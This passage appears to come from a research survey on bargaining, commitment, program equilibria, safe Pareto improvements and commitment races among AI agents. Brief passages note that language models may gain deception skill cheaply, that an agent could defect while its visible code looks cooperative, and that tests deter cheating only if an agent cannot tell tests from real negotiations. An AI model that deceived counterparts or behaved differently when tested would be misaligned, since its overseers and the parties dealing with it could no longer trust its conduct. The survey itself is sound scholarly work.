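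A record of refused deals is weaker evidence that an agent is inflexible. A flexible agent can build the same record by refusing offers it would rather accept, though its owner loses the surplus from each deal it refuses. That loss could deter faking, but it won't if an agent with a bad record can start again under a new name.

Heller and Mohlin's condition is less encouraging. They assume that skill at deception takes substantial resources, because brains use energy and time spent learning to deceive can't be spent on other things. A language model may acquire the skill as a by-product of learning to write and reason, and every further copy has it without more training. The extra resources needed could then be close to zero, and cooperation would be stable only where nobody can gain by deviating. Having everyone use the same language model would not necessarily prevent deception. Equally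 skilled agents cannot deceive each other in Heller and Mohlin's model, but that result also assumes that they see each other's preferences perfectly, and two copies of a language model with different hidden instructions do not.

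## Refusing to yield when the other side cannot tell whether you are bound

A counterpart that cannot check whether a bargainer is bound has to act on a guess and revise it if the bargainer keeps refusing. Economists have modelled this in two ways. Either both sides try to bind themselves without knowing whether they will succeed, or a few bargainers are stubborn from the start and the others can imitate them.

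### When both sides try to commit

Crawford (1982) gave Schelling's ideas on commitment their first rigorous model, according to Miettinen's chapter in *Bargaining*, edited by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman (2022). Both bargainers first announce a demand. Each then learns how much it would lose by backing down, an amount that is partly random, and decides whether to back down. Occasionally the loss is so large that no deal could make up for it. If losses that large are not very likely, the only equilibrium is for both sides to make aggressive demands that cannot both be met, so they reach no deal if both turn out to be bound.

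Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied a simpler version, in which trying to commit costs a little and succeeds with probability *s*. Suppose the two sides share $10. If neither is bound, they take $5 each. If only one is bound, the other accepts whatever the bound side leaves.

Committing to exactly $5 wastes money, because an unbound bargainer does just as well. But if one side stays unbound, the other gains by trying to claim everything. With *s* = 50%, it gets $10 half the time and $5 otherwise, for an average of $7.50. The unbound side averages only $2.50. If it also tried to claim everything, it would average $3.75, because it would get $10 in the quarter of cases where only its attempt succeeds and $5 in the quarter where both fail. So both sides try to claim everything, and each ends up with $3.75 minus the cost of trying, instead of $5.

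The talks fail whenever both attempts succeed, which happens with probability *s*². More reliable commitments therefore make failure more likely. At *s* = 90%, the talks fail 81% of the time and each side expects $0.95. One side can safely give up trying only when success is certain, because it then has no chance of being the only one bound.

Letting one side move first can prevent this waste. Suppose the second side sees the first side's demand but not whether the attempt to commit worked. At *s* = 90%, the first side can demand up to about $9.44 before the second does better by also trying to commit. With that demand, the first side expects $9.00 and the second $1.00, so both do better than when they commit at the same time. Miettinen reports that Li (2011) and Chung and Wood (2019) found this kind of efficient outcome. The outcome requires the second side to see the exact demand, and Miettinen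 uses Bagwell's reasoning to argue that noise in that observation would bring the conflict back.

Commitments that lapse lead to delay instead of a permanent failure to agree. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments lapse at random, and bargainers who are no longer bound can make new ones. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and agree once one commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. Miettinen and Vanberg (2020) found that aggressive commitments can make delay unavoidable when a group needs unanimity, but that agreement is immediate under majority rule because a majority can leave out the group's most stubborn members.

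People have been less aggressive than these models predict, at least when commitments are visible. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide €12. A proposer made one offer to a responder, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. A self-interested responder who could commit in advance should have demanded €10, but most demanded about half. In late rounds almost every pair reached a deal, whether only responders or both players could commit. Without advance commitments, a significant share of pairs still failed to agree. But every commitment was binding and both players saw it, so the result does not show how people behave when an attempt to commit may fail.

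### A small chance of facing a stubborn opponent

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) assume that a few bargainers are *stubborn*: they always demand a fixed share and never accept less. The rest are flexible but can pretend to be stubborn. Suppose two players are dividing a surplus of 1 and each demands 0.6. Either can end the dispute by accepting the remaining 0.4. Delay reduces the value of a deal to each player at a rate of 0.1 a day. Player 2 thinks there is a 10% chance that player 1 is stubborn, while player 1 thinks there is a 1% chance that player 2 is.

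The dispute becomes a *war of attrition*, in which each side waits for the other to give up. By waiting, a flexible player 1 loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a day on the deal it could have now. If player 2 yields, player 1 gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. Player 1 is therefore indifferent between waiting and yielding if player 2 yields at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 a day, or an 18% chance on any given day. If player 2 yielded faster than this, player 1 would keep waiting, and if player 2 yielded more slowly, player 1 would give up at once. In general, player 2's rate is

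λ<sub>2</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *α*<sub>2</sub>) / (*α*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to player 1, and *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub> are the two demands. Player 1's rate follows from the same formula with the players swapped, and is also 0.2.

Only flexible players yield, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If the initial probability that a player is stubborn is *z* and the player yields at rate λ, the probability after *t* days is *z*e<sup>λ*t*</sup>. Player 1's probability rises from 10% to 27% after five days and 74% after ten, and reaches 100% after 11.5 days. Player 2 starts at 1% and would need 23 days to reach 100%.

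In equilibrium, both players must become certain at the same moment that the other is stubborn. Suppose player 1 had proved itself stubborn by day 11.5 while player 2 might still be flexible. A flexible player 2 would yield immediately. But a flexible player 1 would foresee this and stop yielding shortly beforehand, so it could not have kept yielding at the steady rate the equilibrium requires.

Player 2 therefore has to make up its disadvantage by yielding at once with probability 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.9. If it does not yield, player 1 raises its estimate of the probability that player 2 is stubborn from 1% to 10%, and the two continue on equal terms.

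A flexible player 1 expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and a flexible player 2 expects 0.40. Neither is bound, and player 1 gains only because player 2 thinks player 1 might be. If each had started with a 10% probability of being stubborn, neither would yield at once, and each would expect 0.40. The remaining 0.2 of the surplus would be lost through delay, even though there would be only a 1% chance that both were stubborn and never agreed.

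### Why modest demands become stronger

In the full model, flexible players also choose which demand to imitate. A smaller demand makes it easier to win the war of attrition. Suppose player 1 demands 0.6 and player 2 demands 0.5, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Player 1 loses more by waiting, because it is turning down 0.5, while player 2 is turning down only 0.4. To keep player 1 indifferent between waiting and yielding, player 2 must yield at a rate of 0.5 a day, compared with 0.4 for player 1. Player 2's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster, and player 1 has to make up for this by yielding immediately 60% of the time.

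The rarer stubborn players are, the longer it takes to build a reputation, and the more it matters whose reputation grows faster. If each player's chance of being stubborn falls to one in ten thousand, player 1 yields at once 84% of the time. At one in a million, player 1 does so 94% of the time. Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero at comparable rates on both sides. If players can imitate a wide enough range of demands, the shares then depend only on patience. Two equally patient players get half each. If each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 5% for one player and 10% for the other, the more patient player gets two thirds. The standard model by Rubinstein (1982), in which two fully flexible players take turns making offers, gives the same shares.

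The order and timing of offers don't affect this result if the demands are already fixed and both sides can make offers often. A player who changes its offer reveals that it is flexible. If the other player might still be stubborn, the flexible player soon accepts the other's demand, so any change of offer amounts to giving in. In real negotiations, however, both sides often give some ground, as both agents did in the bicycle sale.

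In Kambe's (1999) version, as described in *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), everyone starts out flexible but may become bound to a demand after making it. The players choose demands that add up to exactly the surplus, and agree at once. If player 1 has a 10% chance of becoming bound, player 2 has a 1% chance, and both are equally patient, Kambe's condition gives player 1 two thirds of the surplus and player 2 one third. This version may suit AI agents, because an owner may not know in advance whether a model will stick to a limit it has announced.

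### Whether stubborn agents survive selection

Abreu and Gul take the stubborn players as given. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, asked which kinds of player would survive when the more successful strategies spread. *Obstinate* agents make the same demand of everyone. *Responsive* agents, unlike the players in Abreu and Gul's model, can tell whom they face. They take whatever an obstinate opponent leaves and split equally with each other.

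Suppose pairs of agents divide $10, and the population consists of obstinate agents, who always demand $5, and responsive agents, who adapt to whomever they face. Everyone initially gets $5. A newcomer who demands the whole $10 gets nothing from obstinate agents and $10 from responsive ones, who give in. If 40% of the population is responsive, the newcomer averages $4 and dies out, but at 60% it averages $6 and spreads. Obstinacy therefore protects the fair split, which is stable only if more than half the population is obstinate.

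When the size of the surplus is uncertain, responsive agents have an advantage because they can still reach a deal when it is small. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be $10 or $6. Two agents who each insist on $5 fail to agree when it is $6, so they average $2.50. A responsive newcomer gets $5 or $1 from such agents, for an average of $3, so responsiveness spreads. But in a population of responsive agents, who average $4, a greedy agent that insists on $9 gets it half the time and averages $4.50. Ellingsen (1995) wrote in an earlier version of the paper that "flexibility attracts greediness". If the surplus is uncertain enough, responsive and greedy agents coexist, and some bargains fail because greedy agents meet each other.

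The equal split can also collapse when the surplus is certain. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004), in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, simulated 100 agents who copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. The equal split emerged quickly and lasted when there were no responsive agents, but repeatedly broke down when there were. In one run, responsive agents gradually replaced many of the obstinate ones by chance, since both types earned the same. A few agents then began to demand the entire surplus, profited from the responsive ones, and took over. Once these agents met mainly one another, almost no bargains succeeded, and the equal split took almost 10,000 rounds to recover.

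*Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* (Abreu and Sethi, 2003) applies evolutionary selection to a war of attrition like Abreu and Gul's, in which players cannot see whether their opponent is stubborn. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that flexible agents in this model incur a small payoff penalty for their more sophisticated behaviour. Stubborn agents avoid this penalty, and some of them remain in every stable population. For software, the penalty could be the expense of running a large model instead of a fixed pricing rule.

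Stubborn agents survive in complementary pairs, so if some insist on 0.6, others must insist on 0.4. The agents who insist on 0.4 keep greedier agents out, because a newcomer who insists on 0.7 can never make a deal with them. Any demand above half can be part of such a population if flexibility lowers an agent's payoff by a small enough amount, so selection does not determine how unequal the demands will be. The waste disappears only as the two demands approach an equal split.

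This gives hidden stubbornness better prospects than in Poulsen's ultimatum game, where unseen toughness dies out. Stubbornness persists here because being flexible itself reduces an agent's payoff.

Ordinary private information can produce the same behaviour without any stubborn types. Fanning and Wolitzky describe work by Basak (2019) on bargainers with private minimums. Those with a high minimum insist on it because accepting less would be worse for them than no deal, and those with a low minimum imitate them before conceding. An agent with strict instructions from its owner could play the same role as a stubborn type.

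### How much depends on the types assumed

Small changes to what stubborn players will accept can undo Abreu and Gul's results. They give an example in which a stubborn player demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. Suppose it demands 0.6, and so would accept 0.48, while two flexible players would split equally. The opponent can then offer 0.48. A stubborn player accepts this, but a flexible one does better to refuse, reveal that it is flexible and get 0.5, so looking stubborn is now a disadvantage.

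Another difficulty is that a stubborn player may give up later. Wolitzky (2011) showed that waiting for an opponent to weaken is worthwhile if the opponent is more likely to be this type of player than one who will never yield. The decision to wait therefore depends on how common each type is, and a counterpart may have little evidence about that.

The timing of the first offer can matter. In *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015) studied a game in which one player's patience is private information. Adding a wide variety of stubborn players whose demands stay constant leaves a single outcome, with almost no delay. But Fanning and Wolitzky explain that if some stubborn players can delay their first demand, there is another equilibrium, in which a patient player shows its patience by waiting.

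When both sides have a good alternative to the deal, they may have no reason to pretend to be stubborn. In the example with demands of 0.6, suppose either side could walk away and get 0.45 elsewhere. Pretending to be stubborn would then backfire, because an opponent who was convinced would leave instead of accepting 0.4. Compte and Jehiel (2002) proved that in such cases flexible players reveal themselves and agree at once. The argument is weaker when players can imitate more modest demands, because accepting such a demand may be better than leaving.

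### What the other side believes and learns

The numbers in the war of attrition also depend on both players knowing each other's chance of being stubborn and reasoning correctly from it. Wolitzky (2012) asked how much a player can guarantee itself if its opponent is rational but may be wrong about what the player will do. In a variant where players announce a demand and may then become bound to it, a player who becomes bound with probability *z* can guarantee itself 1/(1 − ln *z*) against an unbound opponent. That is 0.30 for a 10% chance and 0.18 for a 1% chance. To secure this, the player must announce a demand that starts at that level and rises over time to make up for any delay. In Abreu and Gul's equilibrium, the player with the 10% chance expected 0.58, so about half of that depended on the opponent having the right beliefs.

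In a population, the outcome also depends on whom agents learn from. In one set of Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, all agents updated their strategies simultaneously every 50 rounds. The average payoff, out of a possible 0.50, was 0.30 when each agent copied the most successful of five randomly chosen agents and 0.46 when each copied the most successful agent in the whole population. Copying from the whole population made agents switch strategies together, so breakdowns were more frequent but much shorter.

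People learn to imitate stubborn opponents. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in a laboratory, where participants might face either another person or a computer that never changed its demand. Participants made the computer's demand more often than in a control treatment without computers, but many still asked for an equal split, and disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts. Some participants opened with demands that gave in to the stubborn one, a sign of the complementary behaviour in Abreu and Sethi's model. In a related experiment by Heggedal and colleagues (2020), the option to walk away reduced imitation, as Compte and Jehiel predicted, but it did not reduce waste, because participants walked away too often.

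Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. If bargainers yield at a constant rate, an unresolved dispute should be as likely to end on one day as on the next. Miettinen cites Kiefer (1988), who found this pattern in American labour disputes. But Fenn and Rickman (1999) found that British health insurance claims became more likely to settle over time. A constant rate also fits other explanations, such as commitments that lapse at random, so it does not prove that anyone was imitating a stubborn type.

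A bargainer that can bind itself must decide whether to do so or bluff. Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, modelled this choice in a population of agents who learn from what others do and sometimes experiment. The population can settle into a convention where bargainers really commit and their counterparts give in, or one where bargainers bluff and are ignored. Massey found that real commitment is more likely to prevail in the long run when a bluff is more likely to be found out. Better bluff detection can therefore hurt the side that uses it, because it gives the other side a reason to make its commitments real.

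## Commitments that a counterpart can check

Bargaining programs that can read each other's code before acting cannot bluff about being committed, because each can check whether the other is free to yield. A program can also commit to an action that depends on what it finds in the other program's code. Schelling's buyer could not make this kind of commitment, since his bet bound him to refuse a high price whatever the seller did.

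In the prisoner's dilemma, only a conditional commitment helps. An agent that binds itself to cooperate only with those bound in the same way gives the other a reason to do likewise, whereas an unconditional commitment to cooperate lets the other defect safely.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

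A *matching program* playing the earlier prisoner's dilemma compares the other program's code with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Matching program** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two matching programs earn 2 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects and the switcher earns at most 1. The matching pair is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the game is played only once and nobody can retaliate later. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*,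 prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when programs play it, however much or little the programs can see of each other.

Checkable commitments leave open how the players divide a surplus. Tennenholtz proved that suitable programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure against an opponent set on punishing them. When two sides divide $10, these outcomes include both an equal split and one side taking nearly everything.

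Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe Tennenholtz's equilibria as very brittle. Two otherwise identical programs defect against each other if one has an extra space or a renamed variable, so two developers who wrote the same rule independently would earn 1 each.

A program can avoid this by running the other program to see what it does. In a design by Oesterheld (2019), the program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright, which takes about 20 steps on average. Each simulation above that one copies the cooperation, so both programs always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5%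 of the time and averages 1.10 instead of 2.

With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more. The number of simulations can double at every level, so if each has its own 5% chance of stopping, the process may never end. A random signal that every program can see solves this by making all the simulations at a given depth stop together. Cooper and colleagues recover the full range of equilibria for their programs with such a signal, and show that without one, simulation cannot support all the equilibria that comparing code can.

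Programs can also look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues (2022) studied a program that defects unless it finds a proof, below some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. They showed that if the maximum length is large enough, two copies of this program will each find a proof and cooperate, even though this looks circular, since each would have to prove that the other finds a proof.

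Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when this program plays against its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. The original program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Neither program finds the proof it looks for, so each takes its default action, and the original earns 3 while its mirror image earns 0.

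### When only part of the program is visible

All of this depends on each player seeing the code that determines the other's action. Suppose each player can make its program do anything without changing what the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if nobody randomises, the only outcomes left are the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects. The other program would still cooperate, and the defector would gain 1.

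Tests have the same weakness. A counterpart that knows only how an agent behaved in test negotiations cannot rule out that the agent will behave differently in other negotiations. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real negotiation.

Even complete access might not be enough, because a neural network's behaviour is hard to infer from its internal numbers. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares this with the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all 302 of its neurons but still mostly fail to understand them. The essay suggests that an agent could instead make commitments through a separate mechanism simple enough for anyone to understand. One candidate is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out a transaction automatically. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*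 (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) notes that such contracts could depend on other parties' contracts. A contract that releases at most $60 for the bicycle would bind Rowan's agent whatever its prompt contained, as long as the agent had no other way to pay.

### Revealing a secret on a condition

An AI that lets a counterpart inspect it to check a commitment can reveal more than the commitment. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war.

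Country A proposes how to divide territory worth $100 with country B, which accepts or fights. Fighting costs each country $20, and the winner takes all the territory. B wins 70% of the time if its army is strong and 30% if it is weak, so war is worth $50 to a strong B and $10 to a weak one. Only B knows how strong its army is, and A puts the chance that it is strong at 20%. If A offers $10, a weak B accepts and A keeps $90, but a strong B fights and A can expect only $10 from the war. Offering $10 is therefore worth $74 to A on average. Offering $50 would prevent war but leave A with only $50, so A offers $10, and B goes to war if its army is strong.

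B could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is B's weak point. A surprise attack there would gain A $10 and cost B $15. A does not attack without this information, because hitting the wrong site would cost it $15. Even if A offered $50 after the inspection, the attack would leave a strong B with $35, so a strong B prefers to keep the inspectors out and fight.

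Now suppose each side submits a program that decides what to do and whether to reveal its secrets, and that can base both decisions on the other's program. B's program reveals everything if A's program is bound to leave the weak point alone and to give a strong B $60 and a weak B $15, and nothing otherwise. If A submits such a program, both types of B gain, A's average rises from $74 to $76, and there is no war.

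DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can support any achievable outcome that gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what it could secure if the others punished it without revealing theirs. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the condition. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result does not apply, because the players can no longer misstate their valuations. In the earlier example, a seller who valued an item at $40 and a buyer who valued it at $60 failed to trade. Neither would want to reveal its valuation first, since a buyer who saw the $40 would offer little more. But each could use a program that reveals its valuation only to a program bound to reveal its own and to trade at the midpoint of the two, which here is $50.

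The result requires that players can withhold private information but cannot falsify it. This is plausible for an army that inspectors can visit, but less so for a buyer's valuation. Rowan's agent could show its prompt to a seller, but that would prove only the limit Rowan had written down, which might be well below what the bicycle was worth to him.

The players must also be able to verify that the program they were shown controls the agent, and to read it without immediately learning the agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box and report only what their programs agreed to disclose. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything else out.

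DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version based on simulation, so that agents need not use identical code. An agent that cheats can still gain a little, but at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game if the chance of cooperating outright is 1%. They present the whole scheme as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems could meet at the time of writing, and warn that agents from different developers might not be able to understand each other's commitments.

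### Keeping the demands and softening the clash

Agents with nothing to hide can still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé give the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their owners. The owners meet only if both assistants choose the same time slot.

| What the assistants choose | Payoffs (first owner, second owner) |
|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1, 3 |
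| Both choose slot 3 | 1, 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0, 0 |

Each owner might expect the other's program to give way to an unconditional demand and otherwise insist on its own favourite slot. The best response to such a program is an unconditional demand. If both owners reason like this, one assistant always chooses slot 1, the other always chooses slot 2, and both owners get 0.

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, and sometimes leaves someone better off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for owners who cannot assign probabilities to what their delegates will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether owners who can would each choose a safe Pareto improvement individually.

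In their scheme, each program contains a default strategy and a procedure for renegotiating. Each program computes what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the defaults clash and both programs propose the same better outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. Here the assistants would still demand slots 1 and 2, but the clash would lead to a meeting in slot 3, worth 1 to each owner.

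The owners may disagree about the replacement, which would recreate the original problem. So each program lists all the replacements it would accept, and the two choose from the overlap. To ensure an overlap, each program also lists the outcomes that give its own owner at least 1 and the other owner exactly 1, which is the least either owner gets in any efficient outcome. If the assistants can randomise between slots, the first program's additions run from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and the second's from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Both include (1, 1), which serves as the fallback. Each list can depend on the other program, so an agent can leave out the fallback when it would displace something better.

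Under the paper's assumptions, each player is willing to make these additions, and each is then guaranteed an outcome at least as good as the efficient one it likes least. A more generous addition might tempt the other side to hold out for it. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some players therefore won't make one, so the guarantee cannot be stronger in general.

This guarantee is weak because if two sides can divide $100 in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing. It adds nothing in Fearon's example, where fighting is worth $30 to each side. It matters when conflict is worse than surrender, as in a war that would leave each side $50 poorer than giving up everything. Sides can do much better than this minimum if they agree on a replacement for fighting. If Fearon's two parties drew lots for the $100, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning the fight,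 each would expect $50.

The proof assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, that they commit without seeing each other's choice, and that their programs can read each other's code perfectly. If two programs seem equally good, a player must prefer the one that accepts more replacements. The rule for choosing from the overlap must also not make either player worse off when they add outcomes that both like at least as much. The players do not need to agree on what is fair or predict each other correctly.

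The most doubtful assumption is that each player expects no punishment for adding the fallback. A counterpart that can count on the fallback might shorten its own list and hold out for more. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) accepts that the published algorithm invites exploitation because it offers the fallback unconditionally, and that it needs reworking.

A less damaging clash may also encourage agents to demand more, just as insurance can encourage carelessness. A counterpart might therefore insist on *participation independence*, meaning that the agent demands what it would have demanded if the counterpart had refused to take part. But an agent could meet this condition by demanding 60% from everyone, even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open whether counterparts need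 a stricter condition that rules this out.

Some safe Pareto improvements might not require code that the counterpart can read. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies improvements that rely on promises whose breach others can detect afterwards. An agent could also give its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, so that others threaten the new goal instead and do less harm if they carry out the threat.

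### The race to commit first

Being able to make credible commitments can also cause the clashes that these schemes are meant to soften. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences may want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth $100. If only one locks in its demand, the other accepts $40. If neither does, they take $50 each. If both do so before either can verify the other's commitment, they get nothing.

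Let *x* be the probability that the other side is locking in its demand at the same moment. Locking in is then worth 60(1 − *x*), and waiting is worth 40*x* + 50(1 − *x*), so locking in is better whenever *x* is below 20%. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each locks in 20% of the time, and they clash 4% of the time. But if each mistakenly believes the other has a 10% chance of locking in, both lock in and clash.

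Conditional programs do not necessarily end the commitment race. If a program lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, the other side has a reason to demand more, as with the assistant that gives way to an unconditional demand for slot 1. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a way for superintelligent AI to escape the race. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the method, and now suggests only that it might stop a small overlap between demands from leading to disaster.

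### Before and after the programs are fixed

Most program games begin when both players hand in their programs. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, from June 2026, also models the period before that, when the race takes place. In the model, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource. Time *T* is the first moment when each knows which single program the other has committed to.

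After *T*, the programs do the bargaining. They credibly report their demands and what they will do if talks fail, such as walking away or fighting. In one example, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

Before *T*, each agent can think, develop new abilities, look for information about the other's commitments, or make a commitment of its own. A *partial commitment* narrows an agent's later choices without requiring it to choose a complete program at once. For example, Alice could publish a rule, in a form Bob can audit, that her program must treat both sides symmetrically, or she could hand her remaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal. This lets her rule out some aggressive strategies early and settle the details once she knows more.

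Alice may also protect herself by choosing to know less. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob could meanwhile commit to a high demand, hoping that she will learn of it and adapt. If Alice visibly closes the channel through which she would learn of his commitment, he has less reason to make it. She can reopen the channel once she has committed to her program. This defence relies on Schelling's point that a commitment has to reach the other side. It is risky because Bob may close his own channel for the same reason, and they may both commit to incompatible programs.

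This is also a reason not to assume a Nash equilibrium. Agents could reach one if they learned each other's programs before choosing their own, but an agent that waits to learn gives up the chance to influence the other. Both may therefore commit while uncertain, and reasonable agents can have different expectations. Past behaviour may be a poor guide if earlier disputes were smaller or the agents have changed since. A later post, summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, recommends asking what beliefs AI bargainers would plausibly hold instead of assuming an equilibrium.

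The argument is strongest for rare, high-stakes disputes. In a market with thousands of similar bicycle sales, agents or their owners could learn what others usually do, and their expectations might become accurate. Because the model does not assume equilibrium, it describes how bargaining can fail but does not predict how often. It also leaves out private information and reputation, and assumes that every commitment is fully credible, though it does not require agents to read each other's source code.

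### Agents that learn to commit together

A race is possible because one agent can bind itself without the others' agreement. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which agents can be bound only together. In each round of its *Markov commitment game*, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The environment enforces the plan if all the agents commit, and otherwise each chooses its action freely.

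The agents in this game learned by trial and error to maximise their own long-term rewards, and nobody programmed them to cooperate. The training method also made each agent consider how its proposal would affect the others' willingness to commit. One version penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than having no agreement, which steered the agents towards deals that benefited everyone.

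In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose mutual cooperation and commit to it almost every time. Without a joint commitment, they almost always defected. They rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other defected, but accepted the reverse. Agents trained independently without commitments ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

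Another game was closer to bargaining, since in any one round an agent could gain only at the other's expense. An agent that gave way lost 1 while the other gained 2, and if both gave way or neither did, both got 0. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns. Over 16 rounds, taking turns earns each agent 8 before discounting, compared with 0 if neither ever gives way.

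The method also worked with up to ten agents in a public goods game, in which the group's contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. With ten agents, each dollar returns 15 cents to the agent that contributes it, so each agent earns more by contributing nothing. When training included the penalty, the agents agreed on a joint plan more than 99% of the time.

These results show that self-interested learning agents can discover how to use a commitment device, but the environment supplied the enforcement that real agents would have to arrange and verify. The games also had natural symmetrical solutions, such as taking turns, so they did not test how agents divide a surplus that could be split in many ways. And because any agent could block the joint plan, none could win a larger share by binding itself first.

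## Choosing a disposition for one's own AI agent

An owner who wants a larger share of the surplus can choose an agent inclined to hold out for it. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. The owner sends an agent whose incentives differ from the owner's own, because the other side will respond to the agent's incentives.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts owners have signed with their agents, suitable contracts can make any *Pareto optimal* outcome of a game the only equilibrium that does not rely on empty threats. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one side better off without hurting the other. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome.

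### Contracts that the other side cannot see

*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) asks whether hidden contracts can also commit an agent. It finds that they cannot change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if owner and agent value income and effort in the same way and everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard. As with unseen preferences, the other side cannot respond to a hidden contract, so each owner wants an agent that makes the best response, as the owner would have done in person.

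Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. Owners often write terms to motivate an agent or to share risk, and such terms can commit the agent as a side effect. A spending limit on an AI agent might work this way. If most owners set one for fear of costly mistakes, a seller has reason to believe that an agent has a limit even when the seller cannot see it.

The other side may also be able to see that someone is using an agent without seeing the agent's contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. A responder who bargains in person accepts $1, since refusing it would leave them with nothing. But the responder can hire a delegate under a tough contract, which pays the delegate only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. A proposer who sees this contract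 offers $5.

Now suppose the proposer sees the delegate but not the contract. The contract could be tough, or it could be a weak one that pays the delegate for accepting any offer. Offering $1 leaves the proposer with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering $5 leaves it with $1 either way. The proposer therefore offers $1 if it believes the chance of a weak contract is above 20%. In one equilibrium, the proposer would assume that any delegate is weak, so the responder does not hire one. In another, the responder hires a tough delegate and the proposer offers $5.

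Koçkesen and Ok find the second equilibrium more reasonable. A responder willing to take $1 could have done so without paying for a delegate, so hiring one is evidence of a tough contract.

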